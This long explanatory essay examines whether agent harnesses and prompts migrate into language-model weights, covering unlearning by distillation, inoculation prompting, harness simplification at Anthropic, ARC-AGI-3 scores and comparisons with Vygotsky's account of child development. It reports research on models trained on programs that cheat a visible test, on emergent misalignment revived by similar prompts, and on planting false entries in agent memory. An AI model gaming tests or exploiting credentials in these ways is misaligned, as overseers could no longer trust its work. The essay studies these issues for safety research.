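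The researchers then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual model recovered much faster. They also trained a third model from random weights to match the English model's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. All three gave nearly the same outputs before the relearning, so the difference must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained. The researchers found the same pattern in models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

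This suggests a way to remove an ability more thoroughly. A developer first suppresses it with an existing unlearning method, then distills the suppressed model into a new one with fresh weights. The new model learns from the old one's outputs, so it picks up the abilities the old model still shows but little of what the old model retains without showing. Lee and colleagues found that models distilled this way relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly, though the result depended on how well the unlearning had worked.

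Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They set the damaged weights to

(1 − *α*) × suppressed weights + *αβ* × random noise.

With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. A larger *α* does more damage, which slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from the start without the unwanted material, using 60 to 80% as much compute.

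The method also slowed relearning on a more realistic test involving weapons-related knowledge. But the model, Gemma-2-2B, lost nearly five percentage points on a general knowledge test. The researchers attribute this loss to a short repair that used only a tiny fraction of the original amount of training text. Most of their other models were far smaller than Gemma-2-2B, and no one knows how the drawbacks would compare for a leading model.

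These results support the removability claim, since deleting a prompt takes a moment, while removing trained-in behaviour can take a large share of the compute used to train the model originally. They don't yet settle the claim for scaffolds, because Korean and multiplication are broad skills, and learning a rule such as inspecting a file before editing it may change the weights much less. A direct test would train the rule into one copy of a model, try to remove it, and then compare how quickly that copy and a copy never trained on the rule learn it.

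### Asking for a behaviour to keep it out

Preventing a behaviour from moving into the weights may be easier than removing it later. Two groups independently discovered the same method for this in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also used Spanish and capitals for unrelated requests. They repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish." at the start of every example. When prompted without that sentence, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals.

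They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The training loss on a Spanish example is then −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats without the instruction and −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 nats with it. For a simple choice between two languages, the push toward Spanish is proportional to one minus the probability of Spanish, which falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push toward capitals stays about the same.

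Several results fit this explanation. With insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention them did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterward, "You are Bob." worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

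In *Inoculation Prompting*, the other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), trained models on programs that passed a visible test by cheating, and asked for cheating in the training prompts. With two of their four instructions, the small model Qwen-2-7B wrote correct programs more often after training than before, although every training example was a cheat. In four of five comparisons, instructions that drew out more of a behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better when used in training, with correlations from .57 to .90.

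The fifth comparison is a problem for the explanation. An instruction can't make the first examples less surprising unless it makes the behaviour more likely at the start. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model cheat, but they reduced cheating after training. Similarly, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour in models not yet fine-tuned on it.

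Another possibility is that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction, because they always occur together in training. The agents that practised household chores with all six skill files in context had learned something like this by accident, and did much worse without the files. Context distillation does the reverse by training the student without the prompt. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction might reduce the pressure on the model to change, and whatever the model does learn might also become tied to that instruction.

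If the behaviour is tied to a prompt, though, the right prompt should bring it back. Wichers and colleagues checked six models and found that inoculation made two of them more likely to misbehave when asked to. More surprisingly, Tan and colleagues could bring back the broad misalignment of their insecure-code models with the opposite instruction, "You write secure code".

In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues confirmed on three datasets that inoculation prevented misalignment in ordinary tests, but that harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation could revive it. This revival was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included written reasoning. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation when training its own models by reinforcement learning, which probably involves both the model's own answers and written reasoning.

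*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to contain the behaviour with an invented token, which should be less likely than an ordinary sentence to resemble a user's prompt. All three new prompts it tested still increased misalignment, although none contained the token. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that most strongly revived a behaviour produced activations closer to those from the original inoculation prompt. Measuring this similarity could help developers choose which prompts to test, since similarity in wording or meaning is evidently a poor guide.

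*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) offers a possible remedy. It restores an inoculated model's inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it does without that prompt. This resembles the correction Wang, Chen and colleagues used after context distillation, and it leaves the same doubt about whether the model has just learned to ignore one particular prompt. The researchers also try paraphrases and unrelated prompts, which can reveal this if someone happens to pick the right one, but a relearning test wouldn't depend on guessing the cue.

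## What developers report about scaffolds in deployed agents

Companies that sell agents rarely publish controlled experiments on their harnesses. But their engineers remove parts of a harness when a new model seems to work well without them, and Anthropic described several such changes in March and April 2026. These accounts cover longer and more realistic tasks than household chores in a text game, but the model and the harness often changed together.

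### Removing a harness piece by piece

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrapped up long jobs too early as its context approached the maximum length, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". The usual way to deal with a full context is compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. Compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the harness cleared the context and started a new agent, which read a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. These resets made each run slower and more complicated.

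Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so the engineer who built the video-game harness dropped the resets and relied on compaction instead. Anthropic later wrote that the resets had become "dead weight".

The resets only worked around a fault that the new model didn't have, so this isn't internalization, though it looks like it. A model that had internalized the resets would do something similar unprompted, such as writing a handover note and passing the rest of the job to a fresh agent.

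Compaction is a better candidate, because the model has to select what to keep. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Anthropic attributes the difference to newer models being better at selecting what to remember, but they may also just be better at searching.

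The engineer's first attempt to simplify the video-game harness had cut too much at once. After that, the engineer removed one component at a time and reviewed the effect on the finished application. Opus 4.6 came out during this work. The engineer first removed the division into stages, called sprints. When asked for a music production program, the new model built coherently for over two hours without sprints. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

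The engineer kept the planner because, without it, the builder started coding straight from the one-sentence request and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious, so the planner was partly supplying the engineer's own preference. The builder couldn't tell from one sentence how big a program the user wanted, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily guess correctly either, so the missing features may not have been due to a lack of skill.

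The evaluator, the agent that tested the application, now ran at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. Anthropic found that the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks that Opus 4.6 did reliably alone, but still helped with harder ones. In the music program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

The evaluator may have mattered less simply because the builder left fewer faults to fix. Suppose the evaluator's feedback leads the builder to fix half of all faulty features. The evaluator then adds 15 working features if the builder gets 70 out of 100 right by itself, but only one if the builder gets 98 right. Its contribution can shrink in this way even if the builder has absorbed nothing from it, and the same caution applies to the resemblance to the expertise reversal effect.

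Removing one part at a time is a sensible way to simplify a product, but it can miss parts that substitute for each other. If the planner and the sprints both keep the builder on track, removing either one may do no harm while removing both does. To check, the engineer could have tried every combination of planner, sprints and evaluator with both Opus models. Those 16 runs would have cost about $2,000 at the price of the music program, though a serious test would repeat each run several times. The published account includes no run of Opus 4.5 with only the sprints removed, so even the older model may not have needed them.

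### From a prompt to a trained habit

Nearly all of these agents work in a loop. The model reasons about what to do, takes an action, observes the result and reasons again. Developers first got models to do this by showing them examples. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote out a few solved tasks as sequences of thoughts, actions and observations, and put them in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Without any change to its weights, the model continued the pattern on new tasks. Its thoughts had no effect on the outside world, but they stayed in the context and could guide later steps. The paper cites Vygotsky's work on inner speech to motivate the method.

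With one or two examples, this prompt outperformed earlier systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld's household chores and by 10 on WebShop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later pointed out that the ALFWorld examples always showed the same type of chore as the test. A model asked to heat something had just read two solutions for heating things, so it may have relied more on close imitation than on general reasoning.

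Yao and colleagues also took the first step toward training the loop into a model by fine-tuning two smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful trajectories from question-answering tasks. When prompted, these models had done worse with the loop than with three simpler methods. After fine-tuning, they did best with the loop, and the smaller one using it outperformed a model nearly eight times its size prompted with any of the four methods. The fine-tuned models no longer needed the written examples, but they still needed a program to carry out their searches and return the results.

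*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of later work, describes a general shift from external scaffolds to trained behaviour. According to the survey, OpenAI's o1 learned through reinforcement learning to reason and plan before answering, and o3 learned when to use tools while reasoning. Moonshot trained its K2 model on many synthetic tool-use trajectories, then with reinforcement learning.

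They express the shift in terms of a policy, meaning the probabilities with which an agent chooses its next action. In the older kind of agent, an external pipeline *f* acts on the model's policy, so the action is *a* = *f*(π_model). In the newer kind, the agent's policy is the model's policy, so π_agent = π_model. The second equation isn't strictly true of the agents that people use. Training moved many of the decisions into the model, such as whether to run a search, but other software still has to run the search, return the results and stop the agent if it exceeds its budget.

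Decisions can also move from the harness to the model without any training. Opus 4.6 could already write code to filter the results of its tools, but the harness passed all of them into the context. When Anthropic let the model do the filtering, its BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

Developers' announcements sometimes reveal a little about training. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks "in a variety of environments". OpenAI also described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction". The second statement is unusually specific because it names a harness function that training targeted. But the model learned to work with compaction, which doesn't mean it can work without it. The agents in SKILL0 similarly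 got better at using written advice before they could do without it.

McAteer argues that models keep absorbing the harness while engineers delete the parts that have become redundant. As evidence, he reports that Anthropic recently deleted 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent. But some of those instructions may always have had little effect, and others may have compensated for faults that later models didn't have.

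### Memory and skills outside the model

Another survey of the field, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), describes movement in the opposite direction. In its account, developers first tried to improve agents by changing the weights, then by changing the context, and now increasingly by building infrastructure around the model. Memory files store what happened in earlier sessions. Skill libraries hold written procedures that an agent can load when needed. Protocols specify the format in which an agent calls a tool or passes work to another agent.

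Zhou and colleagues draw on the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed that aids often change a task instead of strengthening the person. A shopping list replaces the problem of recalling what to buy with the easier one of reading it, without improving anyone's memory. This is called offloading. A model that can read a file may similarly never need to learn what it contains.

The two surveys are compatible because they mostly concern different things. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping information outside the model if it changes quickly, if several agents need it, or if people must be able to inspect and reverse it. They suggest keeping stable, general abilities in the weights, where using them takes up no context. They expect the boundary between the two to keep moving in both directions. For example, a model that reliably produces the right format needs less code to check its output,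 while a more elaborate harness requires a model that can follow its rules.

An agent can also get better at using external memory, much as older children made better use of Leont'ev's coloured cards. Anthropic compared the notes of two models playing Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and written 10 files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. Both models relied on external notes, but the later model was much better at deciding what to write down.

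Another advantage of written skills is that developers can move them between harnesses and models, whereas they can't simply copy a habit from one model's weights into another's. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) describes software that improves a set of skills based on an agent's past attempts. When tested in a different harness from the one that had produced them, these skills raised the share of solved programming tasks by 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points over having no skills. They also helped a different model, GPT-5.5.

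Some parts of a scaffold should stay outside the model however capable it becomes. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens where code written by Claude can't reach them. Its engineers considered giving the agent tokens with narrow permissions instead, but saw that this would assume Claude couldn't find a way to misuse them. That assumption gets riskier as models improve, so keeping credentials out of reach should remain necessary. McAteer agrees that permissions have to stay outside, though he expects models to absorb most of the rest.

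External memory also creates risks. Zhou and colleagues warn that someone could plant a false entry in an agent's memory. The agent might then turn that entry into a flawed skill, and using the skill could add more errors to the memory. People can delete the false entry once they find it, but they may not notice how far its effects have spread.

### One model with two scores

A harness can still greatly affect how well a leading model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long. The table gives some of the scores and rounded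 costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

News reports usually compared the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium. Preserving the reasoning also made the runs cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

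Astra's score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 seems to have required both the newer model and the better harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness, but Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored much lower with similar help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI got 38.3% from Sol with preserved reasoning and compaction, compared with 7.8% in the official harness. (McAteer gives 13.3% as the lower figure.) OpenAI ran that test itself, so the comparison with Astra isn't exact.

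François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the games. Preserved reasoning is general in this sense, so Astra's lower score in the Standard harness doesn't show that it failed to learn some strategy for these games. A person would also play worse if she forgot everything except a few notes after each move.

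The result also shows that memory kept outside an agent's weights can be hard for outsiders to inspect. The higher-scoring harness preserves reasoning that ARC Prize describes as "opaque", whereas the Standard harness stores notes. To make an agent's memory inspectable, a developer has to store it in a form people can read, wherever it is kept.

### Trained in or no longer needed

A new model may manage without part of its old harness because the developer trained that part in, or because the model makes fewer mistakes. McAteer's calculation shows how much a small improvement can matter. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 20-step job only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. A harness that catches mistakes would be essential to the first agent and much less useful to the second,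 even if the second had never trained with it.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) supports this alternative, though not strongly. It tests a harness that software had improved while using GPT-5.4 to see how well it works with other models. All the other models did better with it than with the original harness, by 2.3 to 10.1 percentage points. The suggested explanation for the smaller gains is that stronger models can work out the same coordination themselves from the prompt. But with GPT-5.4 itself, the benefit didn't shrink steadily as the model reasoned more. The harness added 2.3 points at medium reasoning effort, 7.3 at high and 2.3 at extra-high. On 89 tasks, a difference of five points could be chance.

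Experiments with open models show that the harness used in training affects performance. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares two versions of a Qwen model trained on the same tasks by the same method. One was trained only in the ZeroClaw harness, and the other was also trained in OpenClaw and Codex. The table shows both versions' success rates in OpenClaw and Codex.

| Training | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
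|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three harnesses | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Some of what the first version learned carried over to harnesses it had never used, but the gain in Codex was more than four times as large when training also included Codex. *Harness-S* (2026) also reports partial transfer, for a small model trained to retain in its ordinary harness the abilities that other harnesses had brought out. In two unfamiliar harnesses, the model beat models trained with competing methods but scored lower than in its ordinary one.

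Training can even make a model depend more on its harness. In *CoTrace* (2026), researchers improved a model and its harness together, then tested the model on fixing software in a minimal harness from another developer. The original model fixed 34.7% of the problems, and a fine-tuned version fixed only 24.7%. In the harness developed for it, the fine-tuned version fixed 35.0% and stopped without submitting a fix on 64 problems, down from 155. A company that tested this model only in its own harness could easily miss the loss. McAteer's cycle of absorbing and deleting leaves out the possibility that training increases dependence.

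Companies rarely disclose enough to separate these explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model completes tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as customers could with Sol. OpenAI updated its Codex harness at the same time, so the figure combines the effects of the new model and the updated harness.

It would be useful for Anthropic to disclose first whether Opus 4.6 was trained on trajectories from a harness that divided work into sprints and, if so, whether the sprint instructions stayed in those trajectories. Confirmation of such training would show only that migration was possible. If there was none, direct training on the harness would be an unlikely explanation, though the model could have learned similar habits from ordinary programming projects.

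To settle the question, Anthropic would need a comparison model trained the same way, but with other coding work in place of the harness trajectories. It could then run both models with and without sprints, on jobs hard enough that neither always succeeds. Suppose Opus 4.6 completes 70 of 100 features either way. If the comparison model completes 50 without sprints and 70 with them, training on the harness would be the likely reason that Opus 4.6 no longer needs sprints. If the comparison model also completes 70 either way, general improvement would be enough to explain the change.

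Training a second leading model for this purpose would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to take a copy saved just before the harness trajectories entered training and continue training it in two versions, one with those trajectories and one without. Even a published comparison of the saved copy with the finished model would help, although other training during the same stage could also explain a difference.

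Outsiders can look for arbitrary details of a scaffold that a model would be unlikely to invent. In the video-game harness, the builder and the evaluator wrote a "sprint contract" before each stage, defining when the work would count as finished. If Opus 4.6 started writing sprint contracts in an unrelated harness, general improvement would be a poor explanation. Testing the program before handing it over would be much weaker evidence, since any good programmer does that. The check will be less useful for later models, which may have been trained on Anthropic's description of the harness.

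## Where child development and gradient training differ

If a model started writing sprint contracts in an unrelated harness, that would be good evidence that it had absorbed part of its old scaffold, though not necessarily in the way a child absorbs her mother's hints. Some AI researchers think the two processes are similar enough that developers should follow Vygotsky's account when designing training. Their proposals make the best case for the comparison.

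### Agents modelled on Vygotsky's child

*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for "autotelic" agents, which invent their own goals. Earlier autotelic agents followed Piaget in drawing their goals from physical experience alone, and they mostly aimed to reproduce a particular sight or state. Colas and colleagues wanted agents to learn from other people too. They took from Vygotsky the idea that a caretaker's explanations, encouragement and suggested plans become the child's own tools. On their reading, the child builds an internal model of the caretaker, which can supply guidance when the caretaker is away.

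An agent would first learn to use language that others supply, such as instructions, and then learn to produce such language for itself. Colas and colleagues found existing agents that generated their own descriptions, plans, explanations or goals. One of them, IMAGINE, gets descriptions of what it has done and recombines them into new goals to practise. For example, an agent with descriptions of grasping a blue object and moving a green one could set itself the goal of grasping the green one. These goals reuse the categories of whoever supplied the descriptions, so some structure passes from partner to agent. But in 2022 few agents could generate their own language, and most still needed someone else's when researchers tested them. Their goals also rarely outlasted a single attempt at a task.

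Colas and colleagues count as inner speech both the full sentences an agent produces for itself, which people could read, and internal activity shaped by training on language, which they could not. A later agent, in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), uses something closer to the second kind. During training, another model describes examples of behaviour in words, and a program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers. The agent learns to generate similar numbers from its own recent behaviour, which then guide what it does next.

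In the Google DeepMind paper *Position*, Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) start from Vygotsky's law that every function appears first between people and then within the child, and argue that good reasoning is internalized conversation. They say a model should learn to criticize its own ideas by first dealing with partners who disagree, misunderstand and ask for clarification, and that a model whose partners only flatter it will end up with a useless inner critic. They built no system and rely on evidence from other people's work, including an experiment in which training on conversations that resolved disagreements gave results up to 29% better than solitary written reasoning.

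Musat and colleagues say their hypothesis would be wrong if a model trained on solitary reasoning did as well on unfamiliar tasks as one trained on reasoning drawn from disputes between agents. They also concede that conversation may help only because it gives a model more text in which to compute, so a fair test would give both models the same amount of text.

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a model on conversations about competition maths. The teacher could be a frozen copy of the same model with access to the correct answer. The student had up to four turns and earned a reward for reaching that answer. After training, it made better use of feedback, even on coding problems, which the training had not included. When maths problems arrived one piece at a time, it solved 69.9% of them, compared with 62.7%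 before training and 63.7% after reinforcement learning without conversation.

This is social learning in a fairly literal sense, but the model mainly learned to use help. On the coding problems, its first attempts were about as good as before, and its advantage appeared only later in the conversation. A withdrawal test on those problems would therefore have found little improvement.

### Copying outputs and transforming them

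The distillation loss compares two models' probabilities and ignores how either model produced them, so the model being trained seems to copy the other. In Vygotsky's account, by contrast, children transform what they take in. *Conceptual roots of internalization*, by Lawrence and Valsiner, defends this sense of internalization.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a loss that scores only a model's outputs doesn't determine how the model computes them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* examined a small model trained with Deng and colleagues' method of gradually deleting the written working. The model multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, while a model trained without the working scored less than 1%. The trained model stores products of single digits as it reads the question, then retrieves them to compute each digit of the answer. For the tens digit of 12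 × 34, this method needs 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, a total that doesn't appear in the written working (48, 360 and 408). The paper doesn't compare the model's method with the written working, but its findings suggest that the model reorganized what it had practised.

Distillation can have a similar effect. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 with a student that had half as many layers and was trained to match its outputs. On a task about continuing number sequences, the student relied more heavily on fewer components. It merged some of the functions of GPT-2's components and dropped others. But the student was smaller, so it had to simplify somewhere. In context distillation, the student often starts as a copy of its teacher, so most of its internal computation may not need to change.

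All this gives some support to the inspectability claim. A developer who searches a model for the steps of an old checklist may find different steps that do the same job, much as Vygotsky expected a child's inner speech to be unlike her mother's instructions. But the developer can also change the loss to reward a model for matching another model's internal components, which nobody can do with a child. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) rewards the student for matching some of the teacher's components as well as its outputs, and reports that the resulting students outperformed those trained on outputs alone. Matching components only helps with inspection, however, if people already understand how the teacher works.

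### Who decides when the help ends

The developer, not the model, chooses what to delete from the model's context and when. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a schedule in which blank padding tokens replace the written steps as training goes on. SKILL0's last stage removed every file of advice, including any that still helped.

Children have considerable influence over what they internalize. A child may ignore a tutor's suggestion and do something else that is also useful, or tidy up only while her mother is watching. The Estonians Wertsch studied learned the official history but didn't believe it. Such refusal can stop a child from internalizing a rule, or change the rule into something the adult never intended. During training, a model's weights move in whatever direction lowers the loss. The migration claim is therefore more secure for a model's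 behaviour than for a child's.

A developer can choose every word of the training examples and still not control what the model learns. The agent that kept calling tools from a missing harness, for example, had learned something from its examples that nobody wanted. The cause of such surprises is unlikely to be anything like a child's refusal.

Seeking help also differs between children and models, because developers can train a model to do it. Cook and colleagues' model was slow to learn that asking questions was useful, so they added an earlier training stage using conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong answers with questions. They produced these questions by giving the model the solution and telling it to write an informative query. After the full training, the model was over five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete. Wood found that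 children who know less also tend to be worse at asking for help. But a child usually asks because she wants to know something, whereas the model's questions came from a procedure that the researchers had designed.

Rogoff objects that people change by taking part in an activity, without anything crossing from outside to inside. This objection also has less force for models, because a model has a real boundary between its context and its weights. A developer can delete text from the context and measure what has changed in the weights.

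### A teacher who is another person

In context distillation the teacher is often the same model with a longer prompt. The student can therefore learn only what the prompt already brings out in that model. This limits what can migrate, but it also makes migration easier, since teacher and student have nearly everything else in common. Piaget's worry that a young child can't yet take in her partner's point of view hardly applies. (Harness-Zero, which used a much stronger model to correct a small one, is closer to ordinary teaching.)

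Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, argues that the other person is essential. In his example, a small child, Amara, wakes up and says "duck". She may only be repeating a sound that went with an exciting moment, but her grandfather assumes she wants to visit the pond and takes her there. She learns that the sound leads to ducks, and only later that it refers to them. In Vygotsky's account of pointing, an adult also interprets the child. A student model trained on a teacher model's probabilities has no one interpreting it in this way. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, built simple grid worlds where agents can learn from a partner, drawing on Bruner's account of a caretaker who gradually helps less and demands more. But the partners follow scripts, so they can't guess what the learner might mean either.

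Wallis concludes that language models do "primitive thinking", in which they continue familiar practices, such as a chess game or a persuasive answer, without using words to refer to anything. In his view, they would have to learn symbolic thinking through interaction. His evidence includes an old model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played fairly good chess by continuing lists of moves, and a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that found its way by recalling sequences of past behaviour. These cases show that remembered sequences can produce behaviour that looks planned, but not that models rely on nothing else. The multiplication model learned by predicting text, yet it kept track of totals that its text didn't contain, which is hard to describe as continuing a familiar sequence.

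Even if Wallis is right about how models think, that doesn't refute the three claims about scaffolds. A habit could move into the weights, disappear from view and become hard to remove even in a model that never uses a symbol to refer to anything.

### When learning stops and how far it spreads

A child keeps learning after the tutor leaves, while developers usually keep a model's weights fixed during use. This narrows the claim that scaffolding migrates into the model, because scaffolding can enter the weights only during training, and the developer knows when that happened. Fixed weights also make models easier to study, because researchers can give a model the same problem a thousand times under slightly different conditions without changing the weights, whereas a child gets practice from every test.

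Fixed weights make a bad habit more persistent, though. A child who has absorbed a pointless rule may realize this and drop it. A model may follow an instruction to ignore the rule, but it will return to the habit in the next conversation unless someone repeats the instruction or retrains it. This difference between children and models is smaller for agents than for models alone, since agents can keep notes between sessions, and it shrinks further over several versions of a model. SkillCore's training data came from records of people using agents for real work, so what one agent does with a scaffold can end up in another's weights.

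Training on one behaviour can also change others that seem unrelated, as it did in the models that learned to write insecure code. The studies of toddlers' obedience and of self-instruction training found narrower effects, but the three measured things too different to show that models generalize more broadly than children. But a child can understand that a rule covers only one shelf of toys, whereas a model's training examples may fit a narrow habit and a broad one equally well.

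A trained-in rule is harder to inspect and remove when its effects spread to unrelated behavior. A developer who trains in a rule about reading files might have to look for its effects in conversations that have nothing to do with files. Further training might then remove the visible habit but leave a side effect that nobody had connected with it.

### Going back to an earlier copy

Unlike a parent, a developer can return the learner to an earlier state. The developer can save a copy of the model before training, keep the scaffold's text, and go back to the old copy if a trained-in checklist turns out to be harmful. This undoes every change that training made to the weights, including changes nobody noticed, which no unlearning method guarantees.

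A developer can sometimes train the checklist into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly.

Saved copies are at least as useful for research. A developer can train one copy with the checklist and another without it, or compare a model's activations before and after training. A developer who still has the scaffold's text also knows what to look for.

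A child cannot be returned to an earlier state and taught again, as a saved model can. It is still unclear why the eight children in Wood's contingent group did so well in 1978. If they had been saved models, researchers could have taught the same eight using each of the other three methods, or repeated the original lesson with a less lively tutor. A recording of the lesson would preserve what the tutor said, but not the child's state at the time.

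These are strong reasons to doubt the worry in its general form. Trained-in structure is harder to read than a prompt, but a developer who has kept the prompt and the models from before and after training is much better placed to study what was internalized than a psychologist with an adult and some childhood memories. Mostly developers have this advantage, because people outside the company usually have neither the earlier model nor the prompt.

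Going back also gets harder with time. Suppose a developer trains in the checklist in March and new coding skills in April, then discovers in June that the checklist causes trouble. Restoring February's copy loses the coding skills too. To get them back without the checklist, the developer has to repeat April's training. If the examples for that training came from the March model, many of them will contain the habit, and the developer will have to collect new ones to replace them. An adapter doesn't avoid this problem if April's training was done with it switched on, because the new skills may then depend on it.

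If the developer has released the weights, it may be impossible to undo the change. People who downloaded the weights can keep using them, fine-tune them and pass them on. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch. The claim that the change is hard to remove is therefore weak for a newly trained, unreleased model, but much stronger once other training builds on the change or other people hold copies.

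### Shared outcomes, mechanisms and words

Most of the well-supported similarities between children and models are in outcomes. Children who learn on an abacus can calculate without one, and some agents that practise with advice later do better alone than agents that practised without it. Both may keep traces of the old support, as when a child makes an error of exactly five in one column or an agent cites cases from a library it no longer has. Guidance can also hurt a person or a model that no longer needs it. Even when the causes differ, a shared outcome can show psychologists what is possible for a learner, though not how children actually do it. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), for example, argues that a model's ability to reproduce a skill suggests that imitation is enough to develop it.

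Evidence for shared mechanisms is much weaker. The best candidate is very general. Help lets a learner succeed at something it would otherwise nearly always fail at, and the learner then improves by practising what worked. Reinforcement learning with advice is designed to work this way, and a tutor who steadies one pair of blocks gives a child a similar chance. Reorganization is another candidate, but the evidence for it in AI is a small multiplication model, and the evidence in people is mainly Vygotsky's theory and the mental abacus. When guidance does harm, the causes are probably different in people and in models.

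Some similarities between child development and agent training are little more than shared words. "Inner speech" can mean words that a person says silently or a list of numbers that steers an agent, and in training a "teacher" may be a frozen copy of the student. "Internalization" is the most misleading term, because Deci and Ryan use it for coming to endorse a value, which the training experiments did not measure. An agent that still reads each file before editing it, without being told to, has passed a withdrawal test, but that gives no reason to think that it values the practice or would feel guilty about skipping it.
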